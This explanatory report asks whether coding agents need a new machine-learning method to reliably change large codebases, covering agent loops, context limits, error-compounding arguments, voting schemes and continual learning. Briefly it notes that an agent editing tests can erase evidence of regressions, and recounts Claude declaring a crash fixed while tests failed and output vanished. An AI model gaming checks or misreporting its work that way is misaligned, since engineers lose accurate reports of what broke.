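# Do language models need a new machine-learning method before they can reliably modify large programs?

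## What counts as a large program, a reliable change and a new method

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, including computer code. Software companies increasingly use these models as coding agents, which run in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Coding agents now write much of the code at some companies, but they are far worse at maintaining existing programs. Even the best agents rarely make a long series of dependent changes to a codebase without breaking something. Researchers, forecasters and engineers disagree about the cause. Some expect more computing power, longer training tasks and better tooling to solve the problem. Others think current models lack something, such as the ability to learn on the job, that only a new machine-learning method can supply. They disagree partly because "large", "reliable" and "new" can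 each mean several things.

Suppose a company's billing program has 500,000 lines and assumes throughout that every amount is in dollars. An engineer asks a coding agent to let customers pay in other currencies. The change touches dozens of files, including the database tables, the code that computes invoices, the rounding rules, the refund page and their tests. A nightly report that adds up the day's takings must also change, or it will add yen to dollars. The report's code doesn't contain the word "invoice", so a search for that word would miss it.

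### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The request first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness builds a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current directory and, at the end, the request. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and the model generates more tokens in response. These form either a message to the engineer who made the request or a tool call, such as a command that searches the program for "dollar". After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model returns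 a message without a tool call.

The model retains nothing between calls. Codex resends the entire conversation each time, partly, Bolin explains, to accommodate customers who want OpenAI to store none of their data. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, don't change after release, so they contain nothing about a private billing program that wasn't in the training data. If the agent opens the nightly report after thirty tool calls and the model writes that the report also needs changing, that discovery exists only as text in the prompt.

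The prompt cannot outgrow the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can take into account in one call. When the conversation passes a set threshold, Codex performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to start compaction by hand, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. If compaction drops the remark about the nightly report, the agent has to find the report again without any pointer to it in the remaining text.

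The main safeguard is the test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected values. The agent runs the suite with the same tools, the harness adds any failures to the prompt, and the model tries to fix them in its next calls. The suite catches a regression (behaviour that worked before the change and fails after it) only if a test covers that behaviour. If no test covers the nightly report, the suite can pass even when the report's takings are wrong.

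Test suites play a second part, in training. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text and code by having it predict each next token, a stage known as pre-training. Reinforcement learning follows. Developers set the model a task, let it make many attempts in a harness, and score each attempt with a verifier, a program such as a test suite that decides whether the work is correct. An algorithm then shifts the weights so that the choices in successful attempts become more probable. In the simplest textbook form, an attempt τ with reward R (1 if every test passes, 0 if not) moves the weights θ in the direction

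(R − b) · ∇θ log pθ(τ),

where pθ(τ) is the probability of that attempt under the current weights and b is the average reward on the task. An attempt that passes where most others fail therefore moves the weights strongly towards itself, and a failed attempt moves them away. The reward need not come from tests. Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists human raters, models that imitate human raters, and checks such as unit tests, each of which exercises one small piece of code.

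### How much of the program fits

A common rule of thumb is that a line of code is about 10 tokens. 16x Prompt's *Code to Tokens Conversion* gives developers this figure for estimating their usage, and Nethermind's *Billable Lines of Code* uses it to price automated code audits. A measurement is better evidence, since rules of thumb are often copied from one another. *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints* (2026) measured 2,688 files and found a quarter of a token per byte, or roughly per character. At that rate, 10 tokens make a line of 40 characters, a plausible average for code that includes blank lines and lone brackets. Individual strings can be far from the average. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious packages, gives the example of "Hello World", which is 2 tokens, while the shorter but unusual name "\_0x50e6" is 6.

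The billing program thus comes to

500,000 lines × 10 tokens per line = 5,000,000 tokens.

If the billing program's lines average 30 characters, it comes to 3.75 million tokens, and if they average 50, it comes to 6.25 million. Either way, it is several times larger than the context windows of the leading models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists windows of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Not all of a window is available for input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the previous version, lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which the billing program would fill about five and a half times over. Instructions, conversation history and tool output also take up some of that space.

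The startup Refiant launched a model with a larger window, of 10 million tokens, in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). The whole billing program would fit into it twice. But most leading models begin to degrade at a few hundred thousand tokens, well short of their nominal limits, according to the same article. Google's figures for its newest models are better. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives a score of 95.2% on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. A high score shows that a model can use a long input, but GraphWalks does not involve understanding a program.

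An agent doesn't need to see the whole program either, any more than an engineer does. *SwingArena* (2025), a benchmark in which models repair reported faults, reports that 20 retrieved files take up about 8,000 tokens in Go, 29,000 in Python, 37,000 in Rust and 54,000 in C++. Forty C++ files would take up about 109,000 tokens, a tenth of a current context window. The forty files that the currency change touches would therefore fit easily, and the hard part is finding them. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article about a study of the obstacles to automated software engineering, the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama explains that standard retrieval is easily fooled by code that does the same thing but looks different. For example, a search for invoices does not find the nightly report.

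Not all engineers would call 500,000 lines large. It is a modest size for work with agents, according to *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with coding agents, provided that the process and the specifications are sound. The Linux kernel has about 35 million lines, or some 350 million tokens, according to AI Murmur's *The Token Economics of Software Development* (2025). Size also slows people down. Figures from the software engineer Steve McConnell, reproduced in Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, put a developer's yearly output at 2,000 to 25,000 lines on a 10,000-line project and 1,000 to 20,000 on a 100,000-line one. Half a million lines is a useful threshold because an agent with today's usual context window must work from a selection of a program that size, and the result depends on how good the selection is.

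### The most exact published target

The clearest definition of success comes from a forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. They break the route into milestones of rising difficulty. The one they call "engineering complexity" has these conditions:

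- The system can carry out a wide variety of software projects from AI research, each of which modifies more than 20,000 lines in files that total more than 500,000 lines.
- Each project would take a person about a month. The forecast counts working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so a month is roughly 170 hours.
- The system succeeds on 80% of such projects, at the same cost and speed as people.
- Whoever sets the task supplies clear instructions, unit tests and other reliable feedback.

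The preceding milestone has the same duration and the same 80%, but the system modifies at most 10,000 lines in files that total at most 20,000, so it rewrites up to half of the code in the files it opens. In the engineering-complexity milestone, it can leave about 96% of the code in the files it opens unchanged, but all of that code must still work.

The 500,000 lines are those in the files that the project modifies, so the whole program may be larger still. At the average length of the C++ files in SwingArena, about 270 lines, they would fill some 1,800 files. The currency change involves only dozens of files, and an agent could handle requests of that kind dependably for years without meeting the milestone. The definition is also unclear in places. By McConnell's figures, a very productive developer on a project of 100,000 lines finishes 20,000 lines in a year. Modifying lines is different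 from finishing them, but a person who modifies 20,000 lines in a month is probably making many repetitive edits. The forecasters disagree about how far off the milestone is, and they may not all have had the same task in mind, since one group in the appendix reasons about a requirement of 100,000 lines.

An 80% success rate means that one month-long project in five may fail. Lifland and Jurkovic call the figure highly uncertain. They would accept somewhat less than 50% from a system whose abilities were as well-rounded as those of a company's engineers, but they ask for more because AI systems have more uneven skills. A stricter and simpler standard for a single change is that the program does what the engineer asked for and has no regressions. The milestone covers one project at a time and does not require that the code still be easy to change afterwards, although agents have low solve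 rates on long series of changes in which each builds on the last.

The same forecast includes a harder variant called "feedback loops". The project is the same size, but the system gets no unit tests and only a vague, high-level description of what to deliver. Most requests to engineers are more like this. For example, "Let customers pay in other currencies" doesn't specify which exchange rate applies to a refund, and no test exists for a feature that nobody has built.

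### Building, translating and modifying

Reports of what agents can do with large programs mix kinds of work whose results can be checked in different ways. An agent that builds a program from scratch starts with a description and an empty directory. It can't cause a regression at the start, because there is no working code to break, and a grader can prepare tests from the description in advance.

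When a program is translated into another language, however large it is, the old version provides a standard of correctness from the start. The MIT article mentions migrations of millions of lines from COBOL, a business language of the 1960s, to Java. A grader can run both versions on as many inputs as time allows and count every difference in output as an error.

An engineer who wants a modified program has no such standard. The billing program must behave differently for a customer in Osaka and exactly as before for one in Ohio, and no program that does both exists for comparison. The old tests help only in part because some of them become wrong, such as one that expects a dollar sign on every invoice. The agent therefore has to edit the tests along with the code, which also lets it remove the evidence of a real regression. New tests that the agent writes may not make up for this, since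 Alex Gu, the study's first author, finds the unit tests that models produce superficial. Some damage shows up in no test because it only makes the program's structure harder to change later. For these reasons, modification is the hardest of the three kinds of work to grade, and Gu, Solar-Lezama and their colleagues asked in 2025 for shared evaluations of refactoring (restructuring code without altering its behaviour) quality and of how long bug fixes last.

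Success at one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of success at another. The FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to *Timelines Forecast* say that nobody knows how much harder it is for an AI system to create a project of a given length than to find and fix bugs that require changing 1% of it.

### Four degrees of novelty

Proposals for closing the gap differ in how much of the present way of building coding agents they would alter.

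| Step | What changes | What it could mean for the billing program | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness | The software around the model | A tool that traces every amount of money through the code, so that the nightly report turns up | Extension |
| More compute and longer training tasks | The quantity of training, with the same procedure | Reinforcement learning on changes that take weeks instead of hours | Extension |
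| New training method, same kind of network | The way the weights are set before release | A training signal for changes that no test suite can score | New method |
| New architecture, or learning after release | The network itself, or the rule that its weights stay fixed | A model that keeps in its weights what it learned during a month on this program | New method |

Much of what looks like learning on the job belongs in the first row. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 improves its output by using its own notes. These notes are text added to later prompts, and the model's weights do not change. Dividing the work among many copies of a model is also done by the harness. By Anthropic's own account, Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each of which could in principle read a different part of a program.

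People disagree about where training on longer tasks ends and a new training method begins, and much of the larger disagreement depends on this. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the size of the changes a model can make to grow with the length of the tasks it can do. In Lifland's view, a system that can already manage month-long projects should not find a much larger codebase difficult, so reaching the milestone is a matter of extending existing abilities. Schwarz and his colleagues regard a 20,000-line change as qualitatively different from a small one, and too far from what models have trained on for a trend line to be trustworthy. If such changes do require a new way of training, Schwarz writes, developers may need synthetic data, which here means artificially generated examples of good changes of that size.

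People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a method is new. Suppose a company trains a model to judge 20,000-line changes and uses its judgments as the reward. One observer could call this an existing method because models that imitate human raters already supply rewards, while another could call it new because no existing grader can judge changes that large. A workable test is to count a method as new if the company has to change how it scores its training tasks or how it updates the weights in response to the score, rather than only increase the number, length and variety of the tasks.

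Outsiders can seldom apply that test, since companies publish little about their training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), which would fit either reading. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that he didn't rely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for daily work until the model Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, when Claude Code was already nine months old. After that, he says, the default result was generally right. His account suggests that the improvement came more from the model than from the software around it, though it covers only one programmer's everyday problems. It also leaves open whether Anthropic had trained the model longer or in a different way.

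## The argument from accumulating errors

Suppose that the currency change takes a coding agent 100 steps, that each step has a 99% chance of being right, and that any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the first two steps are both right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Every further step multiplies that figure by 0.99, which leaves 0.99^100, about 37%, for the whole change. In general, a job of n steps that each succeed independently with probability p succeeds with probability

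p^n.

The chance of completing all n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows, however close p is to 1. The same agent would complete a job of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Better models raise p, but halving the error rate only doubles the length of job that an agent can finish with a given chance of success. On this argument, extending current methods would let agents finish longer jobs but would never make them reliable on jobs of unlimited length.

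### Errors per token and failures per hour

The best-known advocate of the argument is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told a New York University seminar that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it, including any wrong ones. In LeCun's slides, e is the chance that a token leads outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls as n grows. He called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

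Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun and calculates that the chance of success falls to one half after about ln 2 / e tokens, where e is the chance of a fatal error on each token. That is about 70 tokens if e is 1% and 700 if e is 0.1%. By the same formula, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a session and succeeds half the time must have an e of about 7 in a million. Either fatal errors are that rare for such agents or the formula describes them badly.

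Miranda lists the formula's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini once held a similar view. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) recalls being fairly certain around 2021 that training on next-token prediction could not yield coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, but later models produced it.

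Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured length differently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If h is the length of task that it completes half the time, its success on a task of length t is

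S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

The agent has a half-life, h, which is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. The formula also predicts that the agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 times h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, h was 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Reaching the engineering-complexity milestone, 80% success on projects of about 170 hours, would require a half-life of roughly 530 hours.

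Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many essential subtasks and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success was still above 20%. Ord wrote that if people are better at repairing failed subtasks, the current approach to AI has a notable inefficiency. He also gave a more mundane explanation, that the human figures mix people of different ability.

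### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts another analyst's finding that a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in the statistics of survival, fits METR's data better. It has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the overall scale. With k equal to 1, the failure rate is constant; with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with k above 1 it rises. The estimates came out below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and at 0.37 for people.

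The change matters most when tasks require high reliability. Under a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours reaches 99% success on tasks of about 10 minutes, but with k at 0.6 the tasks have to be shorter than 40 seconds. The milestone's 80% at 170 hours would require a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours with k at 0.6, compared with 530 under a constant rate. METR's data lie between the two curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate implies a factor of 3.1 and a k of 0.6 implies 6.6. METR also fits a third curve, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons twenty times as long as the Weibull does. Ord calls those horizons "deeply uncertain".

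A failure rate that falls over time across a set of tasks may not fall within any one task. Suppose that an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the others. Overall, about 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. Among attempts that survive ten hours, only 7% fail in the next hour, because nearly all the survivors are on the easier tasks. Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*: no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

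Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a task twice as to pass a similar task of double the length once. If the rate rises during a task, the agent is more likely to pass the short task twice, because each run starts again at the low initial rate. Zhao compared these chances in METR's published results. None of the models showed a falling rate at the 95% confidence level, and the five most capable models in the earlier of two data releases showed a rising one. In the later release, the rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people. The result also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and Zhao, the preprint's only author, states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. A rising rate, if real, could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for agents faster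 than they get longer for people. Separating these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Checking the work

The usual reply to LeCun keeps his arithmetic and drops the assumption that errors are permanent. If a check catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

If a model makes an error in 1% of steps and corrects 90% of those errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step. A 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without correction.

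| Errors per step after checking | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the rate of uncaught errors tenfold lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and must complete 10,000-step tasks 80% of the time needs checks that catch about 99.8% of its mistakes.

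A check can also help long after the mistake. A program that breaks at step 10 and works again by step 50 is as good as one that never broke. Miranda proposes a model in which a system moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of recovery at every step. If it has a 1% chance per step of going off track and a 10% chance of getting back, it has about a 91% chance of being on track after 100 steps, and the same after 100,000. Miranda suggests testing whether this model or LeCun's better fits systems that have a verifier, but doesn't report doing so. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter points out that a model reasoning step by step can state a wrong answer and then correct it, which shows that errors don't only accumulate.

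Coding agents have a recovery mechanism of this sort, since the harness feeds test failures back to the model. Under this report's definition of a new method, adding a better checker to the harness is extension, regardless of what LeCun meant by a major redesign. But recovery only helps with detectable errors. If the agent has no way to notice one mistake in a hundred, errors still compound at a rate a hundred times lower, and the chance of success again falls to half after about 7,000 steps.

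For a large program, the dispute depends on whether an agent can detect its own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some evidence from transcripts that newer agents adapt to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action, but that they still struggle when they have no clear feedback or must seek out relevant information themselves. The nightly report in the billing program has both problems. No test covers it, so a suite that catches 90% of errors elsewhere catches none there, even if the agent runs it ten times.

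*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, the engineer's tool for finding copied code. A developer asked Claude to fix the crash, and Claude blamed a complicated recursive function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but so did the tool's output. The actual cause was outside the tool. Two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capitalisation, which the Mac's file system treats as the same name. Claude had in effect checked its work by whether the crash was gone, but the unit tests were failing. A harness that required running the tests would probably have exposed the error, though it could not have supplied the right diagnosis.

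### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, late 2025) shows how far checking can reduce errors. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 moves, just over a million. In earlier experiments, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

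Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt holds the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Several copies answer the same prompt until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. MAKER discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long, malformed answers tend to come from a model that has become confused. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

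p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

When p is 99%, a million-step run has about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake if each step requires a lead of three votes, and a 99% chance if it requires a lead of four. GPT-4.1 mini made errors on fewer than 1% of steps, so a lead of three was enough, and its run finished without a mistake. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a long job rises only slightly faster than its length. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because copies rarely agree on every move in a long sequence. At 99% per move, a copy gets all of 50 moves right about 60% of the time, but all of 500 moves less than 1% of the time.

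The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A few dozen numbers describe the position completely, and each step has only one right answer under the given strategy, so correct answers always match. Errors were also close to independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, although one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and they leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided in this way.

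The currency change lacks most of these properties. Two correct versions of the new invoice code would differ in almost every line, so a vote would need a way to judge whether they are equivalent. And if one copy of a model searches for "invoice" and misses the nightly report, the other copies will probably miss it too and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Letting the copies argue doesn't clearly solve this. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats MAKER as an example of cross-checking, excludes general debate between models from its results because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

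### Dividing a long project

Dividing a project can help even when the pieces are larger than single moves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month of work can be divided, and teams routinely break multi-year projects into milestones. Few year-long software projects are a single chain of dependent steps, as an hour of debugging is. So once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, they might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning, others carrying out the pieces, and all keeping records.

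This claim depends heavily on the word "consistently". A six-month project is about 1,000 hours, or some twelve pieces of 80 hours. If an agent succeeds at each with probability 80%, all twelve succeed at the first attempt about 7% of the time. If someone can identify the failed pieces and have them redone, the project needs about 15 attempts instead of 12, a modest increase. Dividing a long project makes it manageable only if failures can be detected in each piece.

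*On Economics of A(S)I Agents* makes a different objection. If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, dividing the work is a mistake, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial rate. The size of this effect depends on k, whose value is unsettled. If one agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, and each half of the task is instead given to a fresh agent, the chance that both halves succeed is 40% when k is 0.6, the same 50% when k is 1, and 71% when k is 2, which is close to Zhao's median estimate for the most capable models in METR's later data. These figures leave out mistakes made in dividing the task.

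Cotra herself thinks the extreme version of her argument probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that tickets and task lists don't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that sense to complete it might take two months. That is more than 300 hours, about four times the 80-hour limit, so agents that could do all the pieces could not reliably produce the plan. They might divide the planning as well. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version of MAKER in which agents also vote on how to split a problem, but the problem was multiplying large numbers, and the rules of arithmetic already specify how to split that.

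In the billing program, a good division of the work would assign the nightly report to a worker. A planner that hasn't found that the report adds up amounts from every customer will leave the report out of the plan, and the project can then fail even if every worker finishes its piece perfectly. Cotra still thinks division might work "surprisingly well" for a large class of projects, partly because agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do.

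### Undecidable correctness and incomplete specifications

Some critics argue that no error rate would be low enough, because no machine can determine whether a program is correct. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it ever prints a wrong total. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints a wrong total if the checker reports that it never will, and prints the right total otherwise. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a January 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses undecidability and the incompleteness of specifications to dispute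 the idea that language models will replace programming.

Undecidability rules out a checker that works on every possible program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular program correct. Engineers mostly avoid the awkward cases by writing code whose behaviour they can follow. Trail of Bits similarly notes that such limits prevent anyone from automatically proving every program correct, but compilers still translate programs faithfully. The theorem also doesn't limit how often an agent can be right, and the milestone requires success on only 80% of projects, with no proofs. In the formula for checking, undecidability excludes a universal checker with c equal to 1, but it doesn't exclude a c of 99.8% on the programs that companies have.

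The theorem also applies to people. No engineer can decide the correctness of arbitrary programs, yet teams maintain systems of many millions of lines. The theorem would count against machines alone only if programmers recognised correct code by some means that no computer could imitate, and nothing in ordinary maintenance work suggests that they do. Carlini argues more broadly that the proposed limits on language models are assumptions, unlike the physical laws that prevent a tower from reaching the moon, and that models have already passed several of these limits. He still expects some fundamental obstacle, but says he has no idea what it will be.

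Incomplete specifications are a more practical difficulty. The Trail of Bits engineer asked three leading models to translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same answer, which differed subtly from the original because Python integers grow without limit, while in C the result is undefined once the number becomes too large. The correct translation depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which even the full source code didn't show. A human translator would have the same problem, so this too is no argument against machines in particular.

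People and agents fill such gaps differently. An engineer who has maintained the billing program for three years may remember that an auditor once required refunds to be converted at the original day's exchange rate. Trail of Bits compares a language model to a developer on the first day with a codebase, who doesn't know why things are the way they are. The agent can ask or read existing notes, but if nobody wrote down the auditor's requirement, it has no earlier experience of the program to draw on.

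## The argument from missing memory and missing training signal

Writing down the auditor's requirement might not have been enough. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that no document could hold the most important knowledge about a program. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program handles some part of the world, and that code and documentation are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, Naur called this understanding a theory, meaning that a person who has it can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

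Naur's first case is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and advice from the original programmers. But in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made that structure ineffective.

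The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers, who had worked on it full time for years, relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's staff solved easily.

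According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how a new demand fits in. Fitting in a new demand depends on seeing what it resembles. An engineer on the billing program might notice that a refund in yen resembles a credit note for an old invoice, for which the program already looks up a past price. Naur held that rules can't capture such resemblances, just as they can't capture those between faces or tunes. He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documentation alone. He therefore thought a new team should usually discard the code and start again.

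These are two cases from experience, both about people, and Naur thought that a new team would rarely have to start with no knowledge of the old theory. One premise is also weaker now, because neural networks recognise faces and tunes without any list of criteria. The limits of rules therefore do not show that a network couldn't hold the theory of a program. But a released model would have difficulty keeping that theory, because its weights contain nothing about a private program and its notes are more documentation. In Naur's terms, a coding agent has to revive the billing program from its documents in every session.

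### Experience that doesn't last

The modern form of the argument concerns continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The absence of continual learning is central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view of AI progress. Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his production work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these short tasks moderately well, but he couldn't train them as he could an employee. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and explained why, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

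Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who must play from them without practice. His example from programming is narrower. Claude Code often undid an optimisation that he and the agent had worked out together, because compaction had dropped the reason for it. A code comment giving the reason might have prevented that. Patel expected text summaries to be more brittle in other fields than in software engineering, where more of the work is already text.

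Edward Yang's blog post *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026) is about knowing what to do without being asked. An agent that adds a crash reporter and usage tracking to a simple command-line calculator has misjudged the job, but leaving crash reports out of a product with many users could be negligent. Senior engineers can tell these cases apart because they know the setting. When they join a company, they spend a long time reading code, talking to colleagues and doing small tasks before attempting a large project.

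Yang sees three ways for a model to get this knowledge. People could write it all into the prompt, which they would have to do again for every project. The model could gather it by asking and reading. Or, with continual learning, it could accumulate the knowledge by working as a member of the team. It could do so only as fast as events happen, because nobody knows what a feature will do in use until it goes live. On the scale of novelty, the first two are harness work and the third is learning after release. Yang expects the trend in task lengths to break when a job needs more context than the surrounding software can supply while the model works.

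Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), arguing that notes and long contexts, however good, cannot replace changes to the weights. He distinguishes information, which means keeping track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book.

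His reason is that a language model computes each token in a fixed number of successive layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The textbook defines eigenvectors using matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication using matrices. If none of this is in the weights, the model has to work through the whole chain within those layers for each token. A student who spends weeks on the book changes her brain as she reads, so sentences she couldn't understand at first make sense by the end of the month.

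A commenter on the post replied that a model can spread the chain over many tokens by writing explanations that it reads as input in later calls, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes answered that the explanations are more pages of a textbook that the model still can't understand. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

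How far this applies to software depends on how many new concepts a program contains. Suppose the billing program has a "posting group", a "ledger epoch" defined in terms of posting groups, and a "settlement window" defined in terms of epochs. An agent that reads a function involving all three faces a small version of the textbook problem. Byrnes suspects that such chains are why models fail more often in "weird idiosyncratic proprietary codebases". But he also thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks just by recombining what they already knew. Most of the currency change is like that, since exchange rates and rounding appear in many programs. The agent lacks local facts, such as that the nightly report adds up every customer's payments, but it can get these from text.

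### Notes and longer contexts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that he did not think a lack of learning on the job was what kept coding agents from doing everything end to end. He said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not high on the list of complaints he saw about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, reasoning that if a model can get from reading the code what an engineer needs six months to learn, it has done that learning in its context window.

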